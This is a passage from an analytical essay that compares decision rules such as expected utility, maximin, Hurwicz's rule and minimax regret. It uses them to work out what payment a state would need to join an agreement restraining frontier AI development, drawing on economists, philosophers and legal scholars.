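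How much of this sum a country should spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

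Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones runs the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. Spending on safety averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and exactly zero in a third, mostly those with a tiny risk or a weak technology for reducing it. Rough probabilities therefore support spending something in most cases, but the amount ranges from nothing to a large part of the economy.

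An agreement to restrain AI has value to a state even if no one pays it to join. If the agreement removed a 1% risk of death from AI development, each American would gain the equivalent of $100,000. A payment would only have to cover any gains the state expects from AI beyond that amount.

Growiec and Prettner reach more extreme conclusions in the April 2026 version of their paper. Their main case has a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after AI takes over. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (The figure appears as 0.0028% in one sentence of the paper, but as 0.28% in its table and discussion.) If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would go ahead only if extinction was at least 196 years away. Under logarithmic utility, the acceptable immediate risk is 45%.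 Yet a planner with logarithmic utility, living in a thriving AI economy, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

Part of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's few percent comes from how close today's utility already is to its maximum. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the consumption people need to survive. Their results match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts today's utility at 99.5% of the maximum. AI can therefore add almost nothing compared with what extinction would take away. In Jones's calibration, today's utility is 86% of the maximum.

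Jones's figure is easier to defend because he bases it on the value that people and agencies put on a year of life, about six years of consumption. At a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's scale implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, far more than people's ordinary choices about safety suggest. They warn that a measure of individual attitudes to risk may not carry over to the survival of humanity. Their results with logarithmic utility are closer to Jones's and imply a value of about 11 years.

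With logarithmic utility, a planner can value the AI economy so highly that it would pay almost anything to make AI safe, but would still take the risk if it couldn't. Under the settings that give the 87.5% figure, a state facing a 10% risk would need about 1,500 times its expected consumption, every year, to forgo AI.

Some economists avoid converting risk and benefit into a single figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and limits how far development may fall behind schedule, then reports the remaining risk and the lost services separately. This avoids choosing a utility function but still requires choosing the cap.

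### The required payment on the payoff table

The expected value rule gives a required payment of 25.5 when the numbers in the payoff table are treated as utilities, but a limit on utility would change those numbers. In Jones's calibration with a risk aversion of 2, utility can rise by at most 1, from 6 to 7, while extinction lowers it by 6. The table has a gain of 200 and a loss of 100. If the catastrophe is extinction and its value stays at −100, the gain from transformation can't exceed about 16.7. At that limit, developing has an expected value of −15.2 and the required payment falls to −11.2, so the state would pay to join.

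The gap between 25.5 and −11.2 depends on how a government compares extreme wealth with extinction, a question of values that better forecasts would not settle. The probabilities also matter, because moving 8.5 percentage points from transformation to catastrophe would reduce the original payment of 25.5 to zero. Reasonable people's estimates differ by far more than that.

### Repairs that leave utility unlimited

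A government may not want a ceiling on utility. For example, it may see no reason to count the billionth life saved for less than the first. Philosophers have proposed several ways to reach a decision without a ceiling.

The simplest way to limit the tails is to ignore outcomes with tiny probabilities. Tarsney describes the problem this addresses, which is that maximising expected value can require people to give up a large and nearly certain benefit for a minuscule chance of an astronomical one. Ignoring tiny probabilities removes such cases and makes the expected value finite, but, as with the cut-offs *A* and *B*, the answer depends on the threshold the government chooses. Suppose that gains are twice as likely as losses and that both have tails with an index of 1, starting at 1. If a government ignores the most extreme gains and the most extreme losses, each with a combined probability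 of one in a thousand, developing has an expected value of 2.4. With a threshold of one in a million it is 4.7, and every further thousandfold reduction adds another 2.3. If restraint is worth only the payment, the required payment rises by the same amounts.

A threshold also causes trouble when a government applies it to scenarios one at a time. A 1% risk can consist of 10,000 different accidents, each with a probability of one in a million, and a government that ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk. Even with a threshold, AI catastrophe stays in the calculation, because median estimates of its probability, at 5% or 10%, are far above any plausible threshold. Only the most extreme versions of success and disaster are removed.

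The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed a different repair in 2008, which he called weak expectation. If the average result of a game becomes ever more likely to be close to one particular number as the game is repeated, that number is the game's weak expectation. The Pasadena game has no ordinary expected value, but its weak expectation is about 0.69, the sum of its terms in their natural order. The Altadena game always pays a dollar more, so its weak expectation is about 1.69, and the rule correctly ranks it higher.

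This works because the tails of the Pasadena game are just thin enough. The earlier example with tails of index 1 on both sides has no weak expectation, because a single extreme result can outweigh all the others however many times one plays, so the average never settles. Games with fatter tails on both sides have none either. Even when a weak expectation exists, it describes an average over many independent plays. A government that decides once whether to develop frontier AI will get one result, and if that result is extinction, there will be no other plays to average it with.

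Tarsney's own proposal uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some level. He gives the example of two tickets for a coin toss, one paying $1 for heads and the other $2 for tails. The tails ticket dominates, although it loses if the coin lands heads, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. Almost every decision theory rules out dominated options, and Tarsney argues that rationality rules out nothing else.

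The rule works without an expected value and ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game. By itself, though, it gives little guidance on the payoff table. Restraining dominates developing only if the payment is at least 200, because with any smaller payment developing offers the better chance of reaching 200. Developing dominates restraining only if the state has to pay at least 100 to join. If the terms fall between those two, a government may do either.

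Tarsney narrows this range by adding background uncertainty, meaning doubt about how much value the world will contain whatever the person chooses. When that uncertainty is large and its tails fall off slowly enough, it blurs the differences between individual payoffs, and the option with the higher expected value dominates. Suppose the background uncertainty added to the payoff table follows a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side. With a scale of 100 units, restraint dominates from a payment of about 81. With a scale of 1,000, it dominates from about 30, close to the expected-value threshold of 25.5. An option whose advantage depends on a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff needs far more background uncertainty to dominate. A government could therefore follow expected value in ordinary cases and still refuse such gambles.

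Tarsney's result applies to options with a finite list of payoffs, such as the four rows of the table. If the gains from development have no upper limit, no fixed payment makes restraint dominant without background uncertainty, because developing always keeps some chance of a larger gain. The background uncertainty also has to be independent of the choice. A government that cares about all the value in the universe may well have uncertainty of that kind. But if a government cares mainly about its own country, much of its uncertainty about the next century is about AI, and so depends on whether it accepts the agreement.

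## Maximin: choosing the option with the least bad worst case

Most of the payments calculated so far depend on the chance of catastrophe, the number governments know least about. Maximin doesn't need this number because it compares only the worst outcome of each option, regardless of how likely that outcome is.

### The required payment

On the payoff table, the worst outcome of developing is the catastrophe, at −100. The worst outcome of restraining is the broken agreement, at −40 + *c*. Restraining is at least as good when −40 + *c* is no lower than −100, so *c* must be at least −60. The state therefore needs no benefits to join and would give up as much as 60 units to do so.

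Under maximin, the size of the upside is irrelevant. Raising the value of transformation from 200 to 2,000 moved the expected-value payment from 25.5 to 385.5 but leaves the maximin payment at −60. The size of the loss matters a great deal. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the state would pay 960 to join. A government using maximin therefore doesn't have to decide where to cut off the gains, but it still has to decide where to cut off the losses. If the losses have no limit, there is no worst outcome to compare, so the rule gives no answer.

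Maximin counts only the payment a state would receive in restraint's worst outcome, when a rival breaks the agreement. That is also when the payment is most likely to stop, and benefits that would end with a breach add nothing to the value of restraint, however generous they are. Similarly, a state that pays to join would pay more, up to 100, if it could stop paying after a breach, because it would then lose only the 40 if a breach occurred.

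Disasters unrelated to AI can also change the result. Suppose the government adds to its list a nuclear war that causes a loss of 100 whichever option it chooses. The worst outcome of developing is still −100, but the worst outcome of restraining becomes −100 + *c*, so the required payment rises from −60 to 0. The government will no longer pay anything for restraint, even though restraint still prevents the AI catastrophe. Some theorists compare the next-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie. That would favour restraint without a payment, but the government would still refuse to pay even one unit for it, because any contribution would make the war outcome slightly worse.

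### Wald, Rawls and Gardiner

The statistician Abraham Wald brought the rule into decision theory in the 1940s. He treated the choice of a statistical procedure as a game against nature, in which the statistician guards against whichever state of the world would do the most damage. This caution makes sense against an opponent who gains whatever the player loses and will therefore look for the most damaging move. Nature has no such aim, so the rule needs another justification when the danger is an accident.

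In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought maximin was an unusual rule that becomes reasonable under three conditions: the choosers cannot assign probabilities or are extremely unsure of them, they care very little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree, and he did not claim that the rule applies generally.

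In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to define a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of proof is no reason to leave a serious danger alone. His version recommends precautions against the worst case whenever those conditions hold. He gives the example of a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might take the first option. Someone who had no idea of the odds and little need for the extra $50 would be foolhardy to take it.

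He added that the threat has to be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster describes this as the one point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree. Without this condition, anyone can reverse the advice by imagining a worse disaster that might result from following it. Neil Manson, a critic, pointed out that, for all anyone knows, God severely punishes people who form their beliefs in order to avoid future harms.

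*There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single rule can capture precaution. It compares Gardiner's principle with the varied precautions used in navigational systems and finds that those practices, taken together, fit people's intuitions better. If that is right, maximin is one of several ways to be cautious, and a government could reject it and still be cautious.

### The three conditions applied to frontier AI

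Frontier AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well, since there are no agreed odds. Governments may still have a range of probabilities, and the narrower it is, the weaker this part of the case for maximin becomes.

People could hardly accept extinction, and enough researchers take the possibility seriously to satisfy Gardiner's demand for realism. The same condition also requires that restraint leave the state with a tolerable outcome. It does in the payoff table, where the loss from a breach is 40, but a government that regards a rival's dominance as a catastrophe would disagree.

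The argument runs into trouble with the condition that decision-makers care little for gains. Gardiner thought that climate change met this condition because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy. Forgoing frontier AI could mean giving up an economy that doubles every three years, or medicine that doubles lifespans. The legal scholar Arden Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, calls such outcomes "wonders" and gives curing cancer and eradicating mosquito-borne illness as examples. She argues that lawyers and regulators have developed methods for thinking about catastrophes but none for wonders, partly because people feel losses more keenly than gains. Maximin also neglects wonders, because it compares options only by their worst cases.

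Jones's calibration offers a partial defence. At a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth adds only a sixth as much to a typical American's utility as extinction takes away, so someone with those preferences cares fairly little about the gains. But if AI also halves the death rate, the gain is more than half as large as the loss. For a country at half the American average, the gain from infinite wealth alone is two-fifths of the loss. Rawls's condition might therefore hold for a rich state that expects only money from AI, but fail for a poor state or one that expects longer lives.

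### Sunstein's four objections

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same decision because the worst case is either likely enough or terrible enough to dominate the calculation. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, where he says the difficulty arises when removing a danger is very costly or also removes very large gains.

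A later article, Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), takes up the objections to maximin under deep uncertainty one by one. Sunstein thinks the weakest objection is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial, because a government needs no theory to tell it to remove a catastrophic danger when it would give up almost nothing by doing so. He agrees that real decisions are seldom like this, and says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Defenders of maximin then have to drop the condition that the decision-maker cares little for gains, and recommend the rule even when it means giving up a lot. He does not find that position obviously right.

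Rawls's economist critics held that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. If one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, and another offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible, maximin picks the second. Sunstein replies that this example relies on probabilities the chooser is supposed not to have. He concedes that the objection could work when the chooser knows a range. If the chance of disaster is known to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still require regulators to remove it, whatever the cost.

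Suppose a government using the payoff table learns that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% rather than 20%, and the difference shifts to ordinary technology. The expected-value payment rises from 25.5 to about 46, but the maximin payment stays at −60 because maximin ignores probabilities.

Sunstein disputes Friedman's view that people always act as if they had probabilities, using his two Labradors as an example. An observer could infer probabilities from the dogs' choices about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but that doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. Inferring probabilities from people's choices doesn't show that people know them either.

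The objection Sunstein finds strongest is that pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range. He largely accepts this and answers only that exotic cases do arise and some already exist. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. This seems too strong for AI as a whole, since a government may have good reasons to think 60% is too high or one in a million is too low. But a range from 1% to 50% would still be wide enough to leave most of the problem unsolved.

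Sunstein's own test is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a government loses by avoiding it. Answering these questions doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a rough measure of how much worse one outcome is than another. He describes a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. A government following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein probably would not. He also imagines a society facing up to 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic, each expensive to remove. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first hazard and have nothing left for others that are less terrible but 90% likely.

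He concludes that the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up very large gains. In harder cases he leaves the choice to judgement. He adds that strong measures to protect against an unknown chance of real catastrophe are reasonable when waiting to learn more is imprudent.

Without a payment, restraint on the payoff table improves the worst case by 60 and gives up 200 in the best. That doesn't easily pass Sunstein's test, unless the 60 separates extinction from a setback. With a payment of benefits worth 100, restraint improves the worst case by 160 and gives up only 100 in the best. The payment therefore also reduces what the state loses by being cautious, which the maximin arithmetic leaves out. Frontier AI otherwise fails the condition that this loss be small. A negotiator who relied on the −60 figure and offered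 no payment would be using maximin where its own defenders think it is weakest.

### The argument that AI is a prime case

In *Systemic Regulation of AI*, the legal scholars Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) call AI "precisely the type of technology" for a maximin strategy, because its future is uncertain and hundreds of experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. They give several replies to the objection that caution would forfeit enormous benefits.

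One is that many of the likelier benefits bring harms, such as economic growth that comes from displacing workers. Another is that avoiding extinction may be worth the loss of enormous gains, because human existence is already extremely valuable and people will go on innovating without highly capable AI. They also suggest that regulators could relax the rules if humanity needed AI against an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic. Finally, they see a moral duty to err on the side of caution, especially since later generations can still choose to speed up.

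The reply about the value of existence is the strongest, and it is close to what Jones's calibration implies for a rich country. The point about later generations is also strong, but it supports a pause better than a permanent renunciation. The asteroid reply is less convincing for an agreement that halts development, because a state that has dismantled its AI industry could not rebuild it quickly. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and answer that a marginal gain in preparedness can't justify leaving all the other risks unregulated.

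The three scholars argue for oversight of AI as a technology, including approval of new systems before release, and compare it with the licensing of nuclear reactors. They do not want a ban on AI research and development. A government would give up far less under licensing than under restraint, so licensing comes closer to meeting Rawls's condition about gains. A government could accept their argument for licensing and still want compensation for giving up frontier development.

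Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends the same position against *AI Snake Oil*, which argues that policymakers should not act on risks this uncertain. Tokson calls AI a "prime example" for maximin and notes that regulators have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He also argues that the risk is partly knowable, because forecasters can break it into parts, as Growiec and Prettner do, and look for precedents for each part. These precedents include narrow tasks at which machines already beat people, AI systems that have pursued the wrong goal, and species driven extinct by more capable species.

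Together these two arguments support regulation, but they are hard to combine in support of maximin. If the estimates are good enough to act on, a government has a rough probability and can use it, as Jones does. If they are not, the survey in which most experts gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something equivalent shows little more than that the danger is credible. A credible danger is enough for Tokson's main claim, that uncertainty is no reason to do nothing. That claim doesn't require anyone to ignore AI's potential benefits, and he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its uncertain damage to innovation outweighed the harms it prevented.

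### Precaution as governments practise it

Official versions of the precautionary principle are much milder than maximin. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not require governments to choose the option with the best worst case.

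The European Commission wrote the more detailed *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) to settle when and how the European Union should act on uncertain dangers to health and the environment. According to IATP's *IFT Daily News* (2000), it covers cases in which the science is insufficient or inconclusive but a preliminary evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern", so a disaster that is merely conceivable does not qualify. In its press release, the Commission also denied that the principle means accepting only zero risk. CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* (2000) quotes the document as making the acceptable level of risk a political responsibility.

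The communication also sets conditions for precautionary measures. According to EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, measures should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures, and based on an examination of the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. Authorities should review them as the science develops and should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* adds that a producer may have to prove that a product is safe, but only after a case-by-case decision.

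An official who applied these tests to the payoff table would have to count the 200 from transformation, which maximin ignores. The official would also ask how well founded the fear of catastrophe is and whether something short of full restraint would give enough protection. The requirement of review favours a fixed-term agreement like the one Finke recommends. A government could follow the communication and still conclude that it needs a payment.

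This approach to precaution also differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, though by less. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that under the communication, proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". In the Artegodan case, an EU court interpreted precaution as giving public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. This interpretation moves towards maximin by giving the losses extra weight, but a court can give health precedence without disregarding every benefit, and many of the hoped-for benefits of AI are health benefits.

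Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act on the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on treaties, the right to life and rulings about the marine environment. The law is less settled than they suggest. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to treat it as reversing the burden of proof. The closest official text to maximin may be the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, which says that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same standard to AI products, but acknowledge that this reading lacks sufficient international support.

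Another argument for precaution doesn't focus on the worst case. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) takes up a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who compare an option whose consequences people understand well with one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will make the second option look better than it is. Suppose a government gives a one-in-ten chance to outcomes missing from the payoff table and scales down the other probabilities to match. Restraint without payment then has the higher expected value if it is better in those missing outcomes by more than about 230 units on average. Whether surprises from AI would be mostly unpleasant is an open question, and some surprises are cures, as in Rowell's examples.

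### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a decision-maker should judge each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The weight on the worst outcome, *a*, measures pessimism. When *a* is 1, the rule is maximin, and when *a* is 0, only the best outcome counts.

On the payoff table, developing scores −100*a* + 200(1 − *a*), which is 200 − 300*a*. Restraining has a worst outcome of −40 + *c* and a best outcome of *c*, so it scores *c* − 40*a*. The two are equal when

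*c* = 200 − 260*a*.

A government that weights the extremes equally needs a payment of 70. The required payment falls to zero when *a* is about 0.77, and a more pessimistic government would pay to join. Each increase of 0.1 in *a* lowers the required payment by 26, which is more than the expected-value payment of 25.5. Two officials who agree about every number in the table could disagree about whether the government should receive a payment or make one, because one official is somewhat more hopeful.

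Once the rule counts the upside, its answer depends on how large the upside is. If transformation is worth 2,000, the required payment at *a* = 0.5 rises from 70 to 970, and the government will join without payment only if it puts at least about 97% of the weight on the worst case. If both the gains and the losses are unlimited, the weighted average is again infinity minus infinity. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes, so it gives the same answer whether transformation is nearly certain or barely possible.

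### The lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule called maxmin expected utility, which keeps some information about probabilities. The decision-maker lists every probability distribution that seems reasonable, calculates the expected utility of each option under each distribution, and judges each option by its lowest result. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this kind of caution, which comes from the lack of precise probabilities, from giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known.

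Suppose the government is confident that the probability of ordinary technology is 0.5 and that of a breach is 0.1, but does not know how the remaining 0.4 divides between transformation and catastrophe. If catastrophe has probability *p*, the expected utility of developing is 81.5 − 300*p*, while that of restraining is −4 + *c* regardless of *p*. The table gives the result for several ranges of *p*, and its last row makes no assumptions about probabilities.

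| What the government accepts about the chance of catastrophe | Lowest expected utility of developing | Required payment |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.2 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| Between 0.15 and 0.25 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | −8.5 | −4.5 |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | −38.5 | −34.5 |
| Any probabilities for all four scenarios | −100 | −60 |

With a single distribution, the rule gives the expected-value payment, and with no restriction on the distributions, it gives the maximin payment. Between the two, the payment depends on how much the government thinks it knows. Uncertainty of ten percentage points in either direction is enough to turn a state that wants 25.5 into one that would pay 4.5.

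Doubt about the rival has the opposite effect, because the rule judges each option by the probability distribution least favourable to it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the chance of a breach between 0 and 0.3, with any added chance of a breach reducing the chance that the technology is ordinary. The lowest expected utility of developing falls to −11.5 and that of restraining to −12 + *c*, so the required payment rises from −4.5 to 0.5. Good verification could lower this payment by narrowing the range for the chance of a breach.

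Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, combines this rule with Hurwicz's by proposing that regulators average the lowest and highest expected utility, with a weight *a* that reflects their pessimism. He says that this "α-precautionary principle" guards against losing the best case as well as suffering the worst. It supports strong precaution on climate change, but less on nanotechnology. On the payoff table, with the probability of catastrophe between 0.1 and 0.3, the required payment is 55.5 − 60*a*. Equal weights bring it back to 25.5, and it reaches zero only when *a* is about 0.93.

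Farber argues that the method is practical because officials can understand the three judgments it requires. They have to decide which best case is plausible enough to consider, which worst case is, and how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. He also thinks a central oversight agency could set benchmarks so that departments don't apply different degrees of pessimism to similar risks. For an AI agreement, the benchmark would largely decide whether a state asks for compensation or offers to pay, so an official who set it would in effect be setting the state's negotiating position.

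## Minimax regret: limiting how wrong the choice can turn out to be

Hurwicz's rule counts the gains from AI, but a government must first choose how pessimistic to be. Minimax regret, which the statistician Savage proposed in 1951, counts the gains without that choice. An option's regret in a scenario is how far its outcome falls short of the best option's outcome in that scenario. The government chooses the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. Because regret here measures a shortfall and not a feeling, building an AI that leads to extinction has a large regret even though nobody would be left to feel it.

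### The required payment

Without a payment, developing is the best option in the transformation row of the payoff table. It yields 200 and restraining yields 0, so restraining has a regret of 200. In the catastrophe row, restraining is best and developing has a regret of 100. The table gives the regrets without a payment and with a payment of 50.

| Scenario | Develop, no payment | Restrain, no payment | Develop, payment of 50 | Restrain, payment of 50 |
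|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 0 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Transformation | 0 | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| Catastrophe caused by development | 100 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| A rival breaks the agreement | 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 100 | 200 | 150 | 150 |

Each unit of payment lowers the regret of restraining in the transformation row by one unit, because the state is paid for its restraint. It also raises the regret of developing in the catastrophe row by one unit, because a state that developed would have missed the payment as well as suffered the disaster. The largest regret is therefore 100 + *c* for developing and 200 − *c* for restraining, and the two are equal when *c* is 50.

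More generally, let *G* be the gain that restraint forgoes in the best scenario for AI and *L* the loss that it avoids in the worst. As long as these two scenarios produce the largest regrets, the required payment is half the difference between them:

*c* = (*G* − *L*)/2.

The payment of 50 is almost twice the expected-value payment of 25.5, while a government using maximin would pay 60 to join. Planners often choose minimax regret because they think it is cautious. It guards against both kinds of mistake, and in this table missing a transformation leads to more regret than causing a catastrophe.

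The length of the agreement can change whether the state would pay to join or need to be paid. If a temporary pause made the state lose only a quarter of the 200, and it gained the rest once development was safe, *G* would be 50 and the state would pay 25 to join.

### The case for the rule

The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in medicine and climate policy. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he considers a planner who finds no set of probabilities credible. When no option is at least as good as the others in every scenario, the planner cannot claim that any choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable. Manski regards it as reasonable to keep the shortfall from the best achievable result small in every scenario.

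Manski's medical example is a choice between monitoring a patient and treating the illness aggressively. Researchers usually compare treatments with a statistical test that limits the chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment to 5% but allows a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. He objects that nothing in the theory justifies this difference, and that the test doesn't account for how much harm each error does. Regret measures both errors the same way, by the welfare lost.

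A government deciding about frontier AI can also make two errors. It can develop AI that leads to catastrophe, or restrain AI that would have transformed the economy. Banning development until someone proves it safe guards mainly against the first error, while allowing it until someone proves it dangerous guards mainly against the second. Minimax regret has neither default, which is the main reason it suits a choice with extreme outcomes on both sides.

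Minimax regret also avoids some of maximin's odd results. Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that regret depends only on differences between options, so a disaster common to all of them has little effect. The nuclear war that raised the maximin payment from −60 to 0 leaves the minimax regret payment at 50.

The minimax regret payment is also the same whether or not the benefits stop when a rival breaks the agreement, because restraint's regret in that scenario is at most 30, well below the 150 in the transformation row. This holds only while a breach is a moderate setback. If a state that restrained would lose 310 after a breach instead of 40, the required payment would be 100 if the benefits continued and 200 if they stopped.

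In a rough test of performance, Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two scenarios. Choosing by minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost. The advantage is small, and it comes from a test in which the two scenarios were equally likely.

### Restraining in part

Manski also studies planners who can divide a population between two treatments. Under minimax regret, they use both, in proportions that make the two possible errors equally bad, whereas under maximin they still give everyone the same treatment.

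An agreement that caps development instead of stopping it allows something similar. Suppose the gains, the losses and the payment are all proportional to the state's degree of restraint. On the payoff table, minimax regret then recommends a degree of restraint of (100 + *c*)/300, where *c* is the payment for stopping completely. With no payment, the state would give up a third of its development, and its largest regret would fall from 100 to about 67. With *c* at 50 it would give up half, and it would stop completely only if *c* were 200. Each three-unit increase in *c* adds one percentage point of restraint, so a negotiator with a small budget could still obtain some additional restraint.

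The assumption that losses shrink in proportion to the programme may be badly wrong for catastrophe. If a single sufficiently capable system could cause the disaster, a state that halved its programme might still face the whole loss. A cap then helps only if it keeps every system below the dangerous level of capability, and nobody knows what that level is.

### The probabilities behind the rule

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but with only two options it always leads to the same choice as an expected-value calculation that assigns a probability of one half to each of the two scenarios with the largest regrets. In the payoff table, these are transformation and catastrophe, and the calculation gives half of 200 minus half of 100, or 50. A government that thinks one of these scenarios is far more likely than the other has reason to object. Even if it learned that the chance of catastrophe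 was 0.1%, its minimax regret payment would stay at 50.

In Jones's calibration of the earlier choice between infinite consumption and extinction, *G* is 1 and *L* is 6, so the state would accept a fall in utility of 2.5 to secure restraint, which means giving up 71% of its consumption. If AI would also halve the death rate, the state would still give up 57%, although under expected utility no amount of money would persuade it to restrain if the risk were below 25%. Anyone who thought the risk was 1% would find both sacrifices absurd.

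With more than two options, there may be no probabilities under which the minimax regret choice is best. Anderson and Zachary construct such a case with three options and three scenarios. The rule therefore can't serve as a neutral substitute for assuming equal probabilities.

A government that has some idea of the probabilities can use minimax expected regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015), a paper on a related rule, notes that minimax regret extends easily in this way to a set of probability distributions. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected regret under every distribution and judges the option by the highest result. The table applies this rule to the payoff table, using the same ranges as before for the chance of catastrophe, and also shows the payments under maxmin expected utility.

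| What the government accepts about the chance of catastrophe | Payment under maxmin expected utility | Payment under minimax expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.2 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | −4.5 | 29.6 |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | −34.5 | 32.5 |
| Any probabilities for all four scenarios | −60 | 50 |

Minimax expected regret depends on both ends of the range, because a lower chance of catastrophe here means a higher chance of transformation. The payment therefore changes by only a few units, and two governments with different ranges would find it easier to agree on a payment under this rule, provided they agreed on the payoffs.

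### When the extremes have no limit

The half-difference formula needs a largest gain and a largest loss. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) assumes an upper limit on utility because regret would otherwise not be finite. If only the gains or only the losses are unlimited, the rule gives the same extreme answers as an infinite expected value. If both are unlimited, *G* − *L* is undefined, as the expected value was.

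Cutting off the extremes makes the rule usable again, but its answer then depends on the cut-offs even more than an expected value does. In the earlier example with tails of index 1, cut-offs of 1,000,000 for gains and 1,000 for losses gave a required payment of 3.45 under expected value. Minimax regret gives 499,500 with the same cut-offs and −499,500 if they are swapped. The difference arises because minimax regret gives extreme outcomes full weight however rare they are, while an expected value gives them less weight as they become rarer.

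In the payoff table, raising the value of transformation from 200 to 2,000 increases the payment a state would need to join under minimax regret from 50 to 950. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the state would pay 400 to join. Both changes in the payment are two and a half times as large as under expected value. Minimax regret is the rule most directly suited to cases with both extreme gains and extreme losses, but a government must be able to say how large they are. A utility scale with a floor and a ceiling, as in Jones's case with extinction at 0, limits both, but the choice of scale then largely determines the answer.

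### How a third option can reverse the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that a new option can reverse the ranking of two others even if nobody chooses it. Suppose the state is offered 60 for restraint and accepts, because that exceeds the required 50. Before it signs, someone proposes a slower joint programme in which the parties develop AI together.

The state would share in any party's discoveries, so a transformation would be worth 250. Slower work with more checks would limit the loss from a catastrophe to 20. But if a rival left and took the programme's research with it, the state would lose 150.

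| Scenario | Develop | Restrain, payment of 60 | Joint programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Transformation | 200 | 60 | 250 |
| Catastrophe caused by development | −100 | 60 | −20 |
| A rival breaks the agreement | −10 | 20 | −150 |
| Largest regret before the proposal | 160 | 140 | |
| Largest regret after the proposal | 160 | 190 | 170 |

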